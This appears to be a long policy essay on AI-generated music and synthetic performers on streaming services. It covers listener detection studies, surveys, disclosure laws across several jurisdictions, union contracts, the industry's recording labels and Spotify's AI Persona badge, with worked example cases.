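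For each pair, participants could name one song as the AI one, or answer "both", "neither" or "can't say". They named one song in 57% of their answers. When they did, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs, which is statistically no better than guessing, 66% on similar pairs, and 75% on similar pairs with lyrics. Counting every answer, including the 36% that wrongly said "both" or "neither", they were right 34% of the time. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music services did better, and older people did worse. Those who answered correctly were more likely to mention the vocals, the sound or the production.

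In two smaller studies, listeners also often failed to tell human music from AI music. In *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026), 20 people with at least 11 years of musical education compared real Beethoven with machine-made music in his style. Nine took the Beethoven for the human piece, nine took the machine's, and two were unsure. That study used instrumental music, so it can't show whether people would notice an artificial singer. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 80.4% of listeners took the calm human piece for AI, and 76.5% took the calm AI piece for human.

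Spotting AI music is harder in real listening conditions than in any of these tests. Someone playing Discover Weekly hears one song at a time, has no similar human song to compare it with, and isn't listening for AI. The generators also keep improving. Scientific American noted that Suno had already released a more advanced model by the time Figueiredo and colleagues published their results. The random-pair score is therefore probably the best guide to detection on a streaming service, and it may overstate how well listeners do there. But the tests measured only hearing, and a listener who opens an artist page also sees pictures and a biography. These studies did not test how well people spot an invented person from those.

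### What listeners say they want

Deezer and Ipsos repeated their survey in 2026, again with 9,000 people in the same eight countries. Wendel and Schwarzkopp report the newer results.

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services should clearly label fully AI-generated music (all respondents) | 80% | 80%, and AI-assisted music too |
| Would want to know if a service recommends fully AI-generated music (streaming users) | 73% | 72% |
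| Would filter out fully AI-generated music (streaming users) | 45% | 41% |
| Would skip it without listening (streaming users) | 40% | 43% |
| Would listen at least once, out of curiosity (streaming users) | 66% | 61% |
| Main charts should not include fully AI-generated songs (all respondents) | 52% | 60% |

About twice as many people support labels as want to avoid AI music. Many evidently want the information but don't intend to act on it, or want it so they can knowingly try an AI song. Opinion also varies by country. In 2026, 61% of Brazilians saw AI as a potentially valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries.

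The 80% figure probably overstates settled demand for labels. Deezer paid for the survey and, because it sells detection software, gains from a strong result. Its 2025 announcement only paraphrases the questions, but the label question appears to have asked whether people agreed with a statement, which tends to draw more agreement than a choice between alternatives. Question order may also have raised the figure. In 2025 the blind test came first, and 52% of respondents said that failing to tell the difference made them uncomfortable. If Ipsos asked about labels after that, many people were answering just after learning that they had been wrong.

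No reported question mentioned a drawback of labeling, such as services mislabeling human musicians. In the French results, 88% wanted a label on fully AI-generated music and 90% wanted one on AI-assisted music, which has much more human work in it. This suggests that people tend to agree when they see the word "label", almost regardless of what the label is for. A more useful survey would ask people to choose between, for example, a label that misses a fifth of AI tracks and one that catches nearly all of them but also marks some human bands by mistake.

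Other surveys show the same general trend. Luminate, an entertainment data company, found that net interest in AI music fell from -13% to -20% between May and November 2025, with an especially notable fall among young listeners, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). In the Netherlands, the 2026 music survey by NVPI, a trade body for the record industry, found that a growing share of people want clear labels, according to NL Times' *Majority in Netherlands want labels for AI-generated music* (2026). NVPI has an interest in this result because its members sell human recordings.

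Almost all these questions are about AI music, so they provide little evidence of how listeners feel about AI performers. A person who wants a label on fully AI-generated tracks may not care whether a band that recorded its own songs has an invented singer on its album cover. Spotify's remark about profiles that seem human is directly relevant, but it is the company's summary of what its customers have told it, made in support of its own new product.

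### The case that nobody is harmed

One can argue, however, that a listener who enjoys a song has received what she paid for, since the sound doesn't change when she learns where it came from. "If it sounds good then I don't mind if it was artificially generated," one participant told Stammer and colleagues, and others thought AI music would be good for studying or relaxing. Some AI acts are also popular. The German broadcaster DW reports that "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, whose instruments, vocals and image all came from AI, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart in November 2025.

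Pop performers have also never had to be who they seem. Singers take stage names, producers assemble bands from session musicians, and in 1969 a cartoon group, the Archies, topped the American charts. Gorillaz, which the musician Damon Albarn and the artist Jamie Hewlett created in 1998, presents itself as four animated characters. In 2007 a Japanese company, Crypton Future Media, released the character Hatsune Miku with a program that sings whatever melody and words its user types in. She performs as a projection at concerts where the crowd knows she isn't real, and neither she nor Gorillaz has ever needed a warning label.

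A label may also do harm. It can turn listeners against a song they would have liked, and it puts pressure on real musicians who prefer to stay hidden. A masked or anonymous producer might have to prove to a streaming company that she is a real person. Spotify acknowledges that artists have "creative choice in determining how they present themselves".

I think the first of these arguments proves less than it seems to.

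A vegetarian who enjoys a soup has still lost something if the cook secretly made it with beef stock. She needed the cook to tell her because she couldn't taste the beef. The examples of Gorillaz and Miku are stronger, and a good rule should accept them. They show that an invented performer harms nobody when the audience knows the performer is invented, so a rule against misleading people should depend on what a reasonable listener would believe.

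Openly fictional acts still raise the avoidance complaint. If a cartoon rabbit released songs that its owner made entirely with Suno, no one would mistake the rabbit for a person, but a listener who objects to AI music would want to know that the songs were made with AI. Existing badges handle such acts awkwardly. In April 2026, Spotify introduced a verification badge for artists whose identity and authenticity it has confirmed, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*. AI Musicpreneur reports that Gorillaz and Daft Punk received the badge, as did angelbaby, a virtual artist who has an animated bunny as a mascot and is listed on an AI music chart.

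### Would the listener have chosen differently?

To separate real harms from imagined ones, it helps to ask whether the listener would have chosen differently had she known the truth beforehand. A Gorillaz fan would not, because she already knows the band members are fictional. A student who plays anonymous piano music while revising probably would not either. Someone who saved The Velvet Sundown's songs believing he had found a forgotten 1970s band might well have.

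In the 2026 survey, 43% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music and 41% said they would filter it out. Taken at face value, this means around four in ten would choose differently. But these are loose statements of intent, since 61% also said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. At least 4% must therefore have said both that they would skip the music and that they would listen to it.

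Listening studies offer a second kind of evidence. *Understanding Listener Perceptions* found that 94.1% of the people who heard unlabeled calm music and preferred the AI piece believed that a human had composed it. Among people who misidentified the music, 79.1% preferred the AI piece, against 14.3% of those who identified it correctly. These figures don't show that most of the people who misidentified the music would have changed their preference if they had known, because people may decide that a piece they like must be human. The results from Stammer and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. Their participants rated 76 pieces, all AI-generated, and liked the pieces that seemed more human better, with a strong correlation of 0.78. Telling people that AI had composed the music had a much weaker effect on ratings.

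A sizable minority of listeners would probably choose differently if they knew a performer was synthetic, though fewer than say they would. That justifies giving people the information, but it is weak support for taking the music away from the majority who would have played it anyway.

The question works less well for the other two harms. Attachment involves bigger choices than whether to play a song, such as following a singer for months, writing to her or buying her merchandise, and the Deezer surveys did not report on those. With clutter, the person searching may recognize every unwanted track and still have to scroll past it, so there is no mistaken choice to ask about.

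### What each harm implies for the rule

A rule against misleading people about the performer should apply when an act presents itself as a real person or band and no such people exist, however the recording was made. The notice belongs next to the artist's name wherever it appears, because many listeners never open the profile. Spotify's badge comes close to this design. *AI Persona Badging* lists the profile and search results as places where it appears, with playlist rows to follow. Exempting openly fictional acts makes sense for this harm, but the exemption should depend on whether a newcomer would recognize the act as fictional. Otherwise, an act could easily avoid the rule by adding a line at the bottom of its biography.

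A rule that helps people avoid AI music has to cover the recording itself, whether the singer is real or invented. An identity badge alone does not help these listeners. Each track must carry information that software can read, so that people can filter out AI music in advance instead of checking labels song by song. Deezer's planned switch, due before the end of 2026, will work this way by excluding AI-generated content from searches. The rule also needs a threshold. The German answers suggest putting it somewhere between mixing, which many people accept, and replacing the singer's voice, which most do not.

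To address attachment, a rule would need to require disclosure when a fan commits something, such as by following the act, paying for a membership or sending a message. Much of this happens on social media and in online shops, where a streaming service's badge doesn't appear, so a rule for streaming services alone would address only part of the harm. Because little is known about the size of this harm, it would be reasonable to begin with the identity notice and study what fans do after seeing it.

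Labels don't reduce clutter, because a page of forty tracks is just as hard to search when the tracks are labeled. Spam filters, better search ranking and limits on bulk uploads address the problem directly, and they should apply equally to human-made spam.

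## Find out what the law already requires

As of December 2026, the law mostly doesn't require an identity notice or a filter for AI music. No country appears to have passed a disclosure law written for music streaming, and the record industry's own disclosure labels are voluntary. *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes a bill before the US Congress that deals with how AI and streaming companies pay musicians.

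General AI laws cover parts of the problem, and they differ most in whom they bind. The person who uploads a song knows whether the singer exists, but the streaming service, which may not know, controls what the listener sees on screen.

| Law | Who must act | Trigger | Notice | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York General Business Law § 396-b | Advertiser | A synthetic human performer on screen in an advertisement | Conspicuous disclosure in the advertisement | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation | June 9, 2026 |
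| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Maker of a generative AI tool | Synthetic audio, images, video or text | Mark that software can read | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for older tools) |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional user of the tool | A "deep fake" | Notice that people can see or hear, lighter for art | Same | August 2, 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Maker of a tool with over 1 million monthly users | Synthetic audio, images or video | Hidden mark, plus a visible or audible one if the user wants it | $5,000 per violation per day | August 2, 2026 (large platforms: January 1, 2027) |
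| China's labeling measures | Tool maker, uploader and platform | AI-generated content online | Perceptible label and a mark in the metadata | Depends on other laws | September 1, 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies offering AI products or services | Generative AI output, with a stricter duty for realistic output | Label or notice, lighter for art | 30 million won | January 22, 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year |

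### New York's advertising law

New York was the first American state to pass a law on digitally created human performers in commercial advertising, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines "synthetic performer" more narrowly than the definition used for streaming services. It covers only digital creations that give the impression of a visual or audiovisual performance by "a human performer who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer".

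The word "visual" excludes singers who are only heard, and the law also exempts audio advertisements. The law doesn't cover cartoon singers, because nobody would mistake them for human performers. It doesn't cover clones of real stars either, but it leaves the stars' existing rights over their names and likenesses intact.

A business that produces or creates an advertisement for its goods or services must disclose any synthetic performer in it if the business has "actual knowledge" of the performer. Croke Fairchild points out that this applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone. A truthful vacuum cleaner commercial therefore needs the notice if the woman using the vacuum is synthetic. The business must disclose "conspicuously", but the law sets no size or wording for the notice. A company that never asks its agency how it made the commercial may also not have "actual knowledge",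 a weakness shared with New Hampshire's concert law.

The law does not apply to newspapers, television stations, streaming services and other media that carry the advertisements. It also exempts promotion for expressive works, as long as the synthetic performer's role in the promotion matches its role in the work. The statute's examples are films, television programs, "streaming content", documentaries, video games and similar audiovisual works. An album is expressive but not audiovisual, so the exemption may not cover one. If it does, a label could advertise a synthetic singer's record with a video of her invented face without disclosing that she is synthetic.

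The statute doesn't expressly let consumers sue. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* infers that enforcement would probably fall to the state's attorney general or another state authority. With fines this low, I expect the law to influence mainly companies that already have lawyers checking their commercials.

### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader than New York's law because it covers all kinds of content, not only advertisements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the details. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on July 20 but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

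Companies that make generative AI tools must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-made. This applies to foreign companies too if people use their output in the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this duty for some tools shortly before it was due to start. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that tools on the market before August 2, 2026, got until December 2, while newer ones had to comply from August 2. The regulation did not postpone the duties of people who use the tools.

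Suno, whose service was on the market long before August, said in July that it was investing in watermarking and in tools that "empower artists to disclose if they used AI in a song". It added that artists and platforms should ultimately decide how to treat these issues, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’*. EU law now requires toolmakers to mark AI output, whatever the artist prefers. The mark doesn't help listeners unless a streaming service checks for it and displays the result.

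**Who must tell the audience.** Under the EU AI Act, the duty to inform people falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the AI tool under their own authority. Purely personal, non-professional use is exempt. Someone who posts an invented singer on social media for fun has no duty to disclose, but someone who regularly earns money from her does. Collecting royalties every month would normally count as professional use, so the rule suits streaming fairly well.

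**Whether an invented singer is a deep fake.** The deployer must disclose a "deep fake", which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to cover anyone who could plausibly exist, and its examples of persons include realistic AI-generated personas, although a literal reading would exclude an invented singer like Gabe Farrow of The Velvet Sundown. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* calls the resulting concept of a deep fake considerably wider than the everyday one.

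The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose, since an invented face can deceive people just as a copied one can. But it interprets the word "existing" very broadly, and a court might reject it. I would not design a rule for synthetic performers that depended on a court accepting that reading.

If the Commission is right, disclosure depends on how the content would appear to its foreseeable audience, including children and older people, even if the maker did not mean to deceive anyone. AI voices for openly fictional characters are not deep fakes when nobody is deceived about the speaker, and the same presumably applies to a cartoon band.

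It is less clear whether every AI-generated track counts. The Commission's one musical example is AI music that resembles the individual style of existing artists. The law firm Philip Lee lists "fully AI-composed music" among the uses for the EU's "fully AI-generated" icon. An anonymous piano piece for studying resembles no particular person or event, so it is harder to predict whether it counts.

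Article 50 sets a lighter disclosure duty for deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose the deep fake, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The Commission counts music as artistic. A product demonstration by a realistic synthetic influencer doesn't qualify for the lighter duty if it only shows what the product does.

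The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), which companies can voluntarily sign to help show compliance, sets a lighter disclosure requirement for artistic works than for ordinary audio deep fakes. For ordinary audio deep fakes, signatories promise a short spoken disclaimer at the start, plus an icon when the listener has a screen. For artistic works, an icon with the letters "AI" next to the audio in the app is enough. The icon must be noticeable without a click by the time someone first encounters the content, so a disclosure at the bottom of an artist's biography would probably not qualify.

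A musician who uploads through a distributor can't put an icon beside a song in someone else's app. The European Commission's solution is for deployers to take proportionate measures, such as contract terms with the companies that distribute their work. They can also rely on a very large platform's labeling tool if the resulting label is clear enough. But a service that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages such services to preserve marks and labels, though the AI Act doesn't require them to.

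The EU's Digital Services Act places a separate duty on very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent marking of deep fakes as one possible measure. This could matter for YouTube, but it doesn't help listeners on smaller music services.

Deployers who break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. For small businesses, the lower limit applies, so a solo producer who counts as a small business and has a turnover of €20,000 a year would face at most €600. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and anyone with grounds to think a violation occurred may complain to them.

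Deep fakes made before August 2, 2026, need no label. That exempts The Velvet Sundown's 2025 albums and its Dolly Parton cover, which came out five weeks before the deadline. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* encourages people to label older content where possible but does not require it.

By November 18, 2026, the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission's (2026) list. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Spotify, Deezer, Suno or Suno's rival Udio. Companies can legally decline to sign, but the Commission expects non-signatories to show how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. It also warns that they may get more requests for information.

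**Conversations with fans.** Article 50 also covers chats between fans and an invented singer. If an AI system answers messages in the singer's name, its provider must design it to tell people at the start of the conversation that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. A fan might learn from a chat that the singer is AI-generated, even if the streaming service never disclosed it.

### California

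California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) deals mainly with toolmakers. It covers makers of generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden disclosure identifying the maker and the system in the images, video and audio that the system creates. They must also offer users the option of a visible or audible disclosure, and provide a free tool that checks whether their system made a given file.

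The law offers listeners limited help because the audible notice is an "option." Someone who wants a synthetic singer to pass as human can decline the notice and upload the song. The hidden mark stays in the file if it survives editing and delivery, but the law doesn't require the uploader to explain it.

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the act's start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large online platforms from January 1, 2027. These platforms will have to detect standard provenance data, which records where a file came from, and let users see it. They will not be allowed to knowingly remove it. The definition of a large online platform covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. This fits YouTube better than Spotify, and a subscription music service that gets its catalog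 from labels and distributors could argue that it isn't covered. The original act also exempts services that provide only television, streaming, films, games or interactive experiences that users did not generate.

An older California law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. It could apply to an automated account that pretends to be a human singer and sells her merchandise. It wouldn't apply to her songs, because listeners can't converse with a recording.

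### China and South Korea

China comes closest to a rule that streaming services would have to follow. Its measures for labeling AI-generated content took effect on September 1, 2025. Makers of AI tools must add perceptible labels to certain kinds of output, including synthetic voices, and hidden marks to the files' metadata. For audio, the perceptible label can be a spoken notice, a short rhythm or a prominent notice in the app. A national standard sets the rhythm as short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

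People who publish AI-generated content online must declare it. The platform then has to check, and the notice it shows depends on what it finds:

1. If the metadata contains an AI mark, the platform tells users that the content is AI-generated.
2. If there is no mark but the uploader has declared AI use, it tells them that the content may be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a label or other traces of AI, it tells them that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

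This is a sensible way to handle uploaders who declare nothing, because the platform can't simply wait for a declaration. The graded wording also avoids presenting a suspicion as a fact. The measures still leave a gap, because a toolmaker may supply a file without a perceptible label at a user's request, provided that the user agreement makes the user responsible for labeling and the company keeps records for at least six months. They also set no fines and leave penalties to other laws.

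South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI products or services to tell users in advance that AI is involved and to label the output. They must also make it clear when sound, images or video that people would find hard to tell from reality are AI-generated, though the duty is lighter for artistic works, much as in the EU. Companies that fail to give the advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

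The duty falls only on companies that offer AI, not on people who use it to make things. Korean government guidance treats a film-maker or YouTuber who uses an AI tool as an ordinary user. By the same reasoning, a musician who releases Suno songs under an invented name would have no duty to disclose the use of AI.

### When an undisclosed band becomes a deception

Consumer law could apply to a synthetic band even if the law doesn't mention AI. Since 1983, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

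The Velvet Sundown's original page would probably meet the first two parts of the test, because a listener could reasonably have believed its biography. A page for a cartoon rabbit would not meet the second part, and a page that prominently states that the singer is fictional might not either.

Materiality is the difficult part. The Deezer surveys help only a little, since they were about AI music. A regulator would do better to ask people who had listened to the band whether they would still have followed it, bought its shirt or saved its album if they had known the truth.

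The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly prohibits misleading the average consumer in a way that is likely to lead them to make a transaction decision they would not otherwise have made. The average-consumer standard is harder for regulators to meet than the AI Act's deep-fake test, under which it may be enough that the content would fool children or older people in the foreseeable audience.

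One could object that the listener has lost almost nothing. People on a free plan paid no money. A subscriber who pays $12 a month and hears 600 songs pays two cents a song, and would have paid the same $12 if the band had never existed. She can also skip the song. The buyers who sued over Milli Vanilli in the 1990s had bought a particular record, so they could ask for its price back.

This reply is a good reason to expect few successful private lawsuits, because many consumer statutes require the plaintiff to have lost money or property. It works less well against a regulator. The FTC can show deception without proving that anyone lost money, and it can order a company to stop. In Europe, the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats even continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. The case also becomes much stronger once the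 fan buys a membership or a T-shirt from a singer who claims to need the money for a tour.

A plaintiff must also decide whom to sue. The uploader wrote the false biography but may be hard to find. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what others post, but not for their own statements, such as Spotify's old "Verified Artist" badge. Spotify could answer that the badge truthfully meant that someone had claimed the profile, but a reasonable listener may well have understood it differently. No court appears to have decided a case about an undisclosed synthetic band, so these arguments rest on general principles.

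### Tilly Norwood and the union contracts

Performers have also sought protection through contracts. The best-known dispute is about Tilly Norwood, a photorealistic young actress generated by AI. Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch performer who runs the production company Particle6, presented Norwood at an industry event in Zurich in September 2025. Van der Velden said that talent agencies were interested in representing Norwood, and actors reacted furiously.

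SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and recording artists, responded that Norwood was a computer-generated character and not an actor, and that the software behind her had been trained on performers' work without permission or pay. Van der Velden replied that Norwood was a creative work and not a replacement for a person. The dispute was about work and money, and a disclosure rule would not have settled it because nobody had hidden anything from the audience.

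The union's 2023 contract with the film and television studios already defined a "synthetic performer" as a digital asset that gives the clear impression of a human performer but is not recognizable as any identifiable one. The New York statute uses very similar wording. The contract excludes an asset voiced by a real person. A studio that planned to use a synthetic performer in a human role, in place of someone it would have hired under the contract, had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment.

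The studios did not have to tell viewers, and the contract did not prohibit synthetic performers. It ran until June 30, 2026, so anyone planning a production now needs to check the wording of the contract that replaced it.

For music, the more relevant contract is the Sound Recordings Code, which SAG-AFTRA members ratified in 2024 with the major record companies and which covers the years up to 2026. Under it, the terms "artist", "singer" and "royalty artist" can only mean humans. It also requires companies to get a singer's consent and pay them before releasing a recording with a digital replica of their voice. A label therefore can't count an invented singer among those it owes work to under the contract. But the contract binds only the companies that signed it, so it doesn't cover a person releasing Suno songs through DistroKid.

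### One singer under each law

Suppose a producer in Lyon uses Suno to make an album by Iris Quell, a folk singer who doesn't exist. He gives her a photorealistic portrait and a biography about busking in Brighton. He uploads the album through a distributor in September 2026, declares no AI use, and then collects royalties every month.

In New York, the producer has no duty under the synthetic performer law, because a song on a streaming service is not an advertisement. In California, Suno has to mark the file if the company meets the size threshold, but the producer doesn't have to tell anyone what the mark means. South Korea's act also puts its duties on Suno, not on him.

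If the Commission's reading of "deep fake" is right, EU law requires him to disclose that Iris's songs and portrait are AI-made. Because the music is evidently artistic, he can do this with an icon or note beside the track instead of a spoken warning. The Act doesn't require a disclosure for his invented biography, since its duty for text covers only writing that informs the public on matters of public interest. If he doesn't add the label, the streaming service doesn't have to add it for him.

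On a Chinese service, the uploader would have to declare that the songs are AI-generated. If he didn't, the platform would have to check them for labels or other signs of AI generation. Everywhere, the performer's biography is the part most likely to cause trouble under consumer law, though it is the least likely to do so under the AI Act.

Suppose an American headphone maker licenses Iris for a video commercial in which she sings and puts on the headphones. If the company knows she is synthetic, New York requires a conspicuous notice in the commercial, even if every claim about the headphones is true. A New Yorker could learn from the commercial that Iris is synthetic and then find her on a streaming service with no notice. If the company runs the same song as a radio spot, New York's law doesn't require a notice.

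The EU would treat the radio spot differently. The Commission would probably regard it as a deep fake because it contains a realistic synthetic voice. Under the code, it would open with a spoken disclaimer. The video would need a visible label, and the lighter rule for art would not apply if the commercial merely showed the product in use. The headphone maker is the deployer, and has the duty to disclose, if it decides whether and how to use AI. If it only commissions the commercial and leaves those decisions to an agency, the agency has the duty instead.

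California's transparency act does not require the headphone maker to tell viewers, and South Korea's AI Basic Act would not apply to a company that only used an AI tool to make its commercial. Chinese platforms would check the commercial the same way as the song.

American consumer law is easier to apply to the commercial because a product is being sold. If Iris says in it that she wears the headphones on tour, the advertiser could be breaking an FTC rule, in force since October 2024, that prohibits businesses from creating testimonials that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists. Civil penalties can reach roughly $50,000 per violation. Singing the same words on her album would not break that rule.

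## Define what must be labeled

A rule can require the producer of Iris Quell's folk album to disclose that software made the recording, that the singer in the portrait doesn't exist, or both. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts these as two questions, "How was this song made?" and "Who is the artist?" In July 2026 the record industry proposed labels for recordings, and in August Spotify announced a badge for performers' identities.

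### Labels for the recording

On July 10, 2026, eight organizations announced two voluntary labels for tracks. IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, and the RIAA led the effort. Three associations of independent labels (A2IM, WIN and IMPALA), the Grammys' organizers, SAG-AFTRA and a coalition called the Human Artistry Campaign joined them. The definitions come from IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026):

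- A track is "AI-Generated" if generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements". The examples are an AI lead vocal, an AI performance of a key instrumental part, and music that came entirely from prompts.
- A track is "AI-Assisted" if people substantially created it but generative AI supplied some expressive elements. It must also be true that "Humans performed the lead vocal and primary instruments."

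The suggested icons are a black tile with "AI" in white capitals and a white tile with "ai" in lowercase. They would appear beside a track much as the "explicit" marker does now, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*. Mitch Glazier, who runs the RIAA, argued that many fans don't mind AI music if they know whether a human took part.

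The examples are stricter than the general definition. A record with a live band and an AI singer might seem mostly human under "primary portion" alone, but the lead-vocal example makes it AI-Generated. Yet the same press release describes the labels as separating "wholly AI recordings" from those where human artists used AI in limited ways. Listeners who see "AI-Generated" on that record will probably make the same mistake and assume that nobody played on it.

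A track with no label may not need one. If AI only removed the hiss from an old tape, it added nothing expressive, so the track seems to need no label. But because the scheme is voluntary, the artist, record company or distributor may also have chosen to declare nothing. Streaming services can also choose whether to use the two labels. Their trade body, the Digital Media Association, asked for recordings to come with fuller and more reliable AI data, but it did not say whether its members would adopt the labels.

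The labels don't cover AI use in lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art "at this point". ARIA, the Australian record industry's trade body, uses the labels' definitions word for word on a page for its charts, so they may come to affect more than labeling.

### A badge for the performer

Spotify announced its AI Persona badge on August 11, 2026. An artist counts as an AI Persona if the public identity on the profile is a "photorealistic human" made with AI. That identity includes profile pictures, header images and album artwork. The badge does not cover the music, which Spotify tells listeners may be fully human-made, fully AI-generated or a mix. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, expects much of this music to be AI-generated.

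The process works in four steps:

1. An artist's team can turn on an AI Persona setting in Spotify for Artists.
2. Spotify also looks for undeclared cases, starting with artists above certain audience thresholds. Human reviewers work alongside AI investigative tools, according to Music Week's *Spotify to flag AI-generated artists with new 'AI Persona' badge*.
3. If the reviewers conclude that a profile represents an AI-generated person, Spotify adds a "Likely AI Persona" badge and notifies the artist.
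4. The artist can confirm the badge, which then reads "AI Persona", or appeal. If the artist does nothing, it stays. Spotify makes the final decision, and it may review the profile again if the name, picture or biography changes.

Listeners can tap the badge to see whether the artist volunteered the information. Spotify also promised that in the following months it would let them report profiles.

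Spotify argues that artists use AI across a "broad spectrum" but that it can make a "clear determination" of whether a profile represents an actual human. PPC Land says that detecting AI-generated faces, unlike AI audio, is neither expensive nor contested. But an AI portrait doesn't prove that the artist isn't a real person, since a shy songwriter might generate a face to avoid showing her own. Reviewers also need evidence that a person exists, such as the concert dates, merchandise and linked social accounts that CBS News says Spotify already considers when it verifies artists.

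The audience thresholds are another weak point, and Spotify has published no figure. It says that starting with larger artists keeps the number of profiles manageable and allows careful reviews, and it expects the badges to cover the vast majority of profiles that users visit. But many people who heard The Velvet Sundown in a playlist probably never visited its profile. A threshold also leaves a new act without a badge while its audience is growing, unless the act declares itself.

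### After the rollout

Spotify's AI persona badges began to appear in mid-September, but playlist rows still had none in early October. According to Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026), by November 13 Spotify listed playlist rows and the Now Playing view among the places where the badge appears, though some listeners still could not see it because the rollout was gradual.

The later version of the guidance for artists is also more specific. Hypebot reports that it exempts profiles that represent a real person, a stage name or a non-photorealistic character, even if the artist makes music with AI.

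On October 20, Spotify called itself the only major streaming service labeling AI-generated artist identities. It had applied thousands of badges by then, but without an estimate of how many AI Personas it hosts, we can't tell how many it missed.

Some evidence of missed labels came on December 7, when Lee (2026) reported in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* that well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue had gone unlabeled on services including Spotify, Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music and YouTube. The leaked document came from a record company, and Marshall (2026), in *AI-generated artists still get millions of plays on streaming services*, describes its complaint as one of inconsistency. Record companies compete with these acts and want stricter labels. Still, the examples are awkward for Spotify, because its reviewers should examine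 such popular acts among the first. An appeal or the gradual rollout might explain an individual missing badge.

### Six cases under both schemes

The hardest of the six cases is a real act, the AI-generated R&B singer Xania Monet. Her creator, Telisha "Nikki" Jones, is a poet from Mississippi who isn't a singer. Jones has written poems since she was 24, and her father's death when she was eight inspired Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know?", according to AfroTech. Stereogum reports that she pastes a poem into Suno, chooses prompts for the music and sometimes generates the song many times before she gets a version she likes. "The lyrics are 100% me," she told CBS in an interview quoted by BET.

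Monet's singles reached the charts, and several companies competed to sign Jones. She chose Hallwood Media, led by a former president of Geffen Records. AfroTech says the bidding reached $3 million. DW reports that figure as the price of the deal, but it may be simplifying.

The table shows the results if everyone declares AI use honestly and Spotify reviews every profile.

| Case | IFPI and RIAA label for the recording | Spotify badge for the performer |
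|---|---|---|
| Someone prompts a song in Suno and releases it under a cartoon character's name | AI-Generated | None |
| The same song appears under a lifelike invented face | AI-Generated | AI Persona |
| A human lyricist uses an AI voice and a lifelike invented face (Xania Monet) | AI-Generated | Probably AI Persona, though Jones could dispute it |
| A singer uses an authorized clone of her own voice, under her own name | Probably AI-Generated | None |
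| A human band uses AI drums | AI-Assisted, or AI-Generated if drums are a "key" part | None |
| A real producer releases fully generated tracks under his own name and photograph | AI-Generated | None |

**Xania Monet.** The recording label is easy to assign because an AI voice sings the lead. Jones's poems make no difference, since the labels don't cover lyrics. Spotify's badge is more debatable. In its guidance for artists, Spotify suggests the badge for an identity that "isn't based on a real person". Jones calls Monet "an extension of me", so she could argue that Monet is based on her, or that the name is a stage name. But Spotify's page for listeners describes a visual identity that could lead people to believe the artist is real, and Monet's lifelike image fits that description.

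The test on the listener page is better for a disclosure rule, because someone who looks at Monet's picture learns nothing about Jones, however personal the lyrics are. A fair rule would apply the badge and credit Jones prominently for the words, much as MTV's corrected credit distinguished Martha Wash's vocals from Zelma Davis's on-screen appearance.

Spotify lets artists license their voices to AI projects, under a policy that MyJoyOnline reposted, but an artist's consent doesn't make the result a human performance. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* defines a digital voice replica partly as a clone used "in lieu of the Artist actually performing". If software generates the lead vocal, IFPI's first example seems to apply, even when it clones the voice of the artist on the cover.

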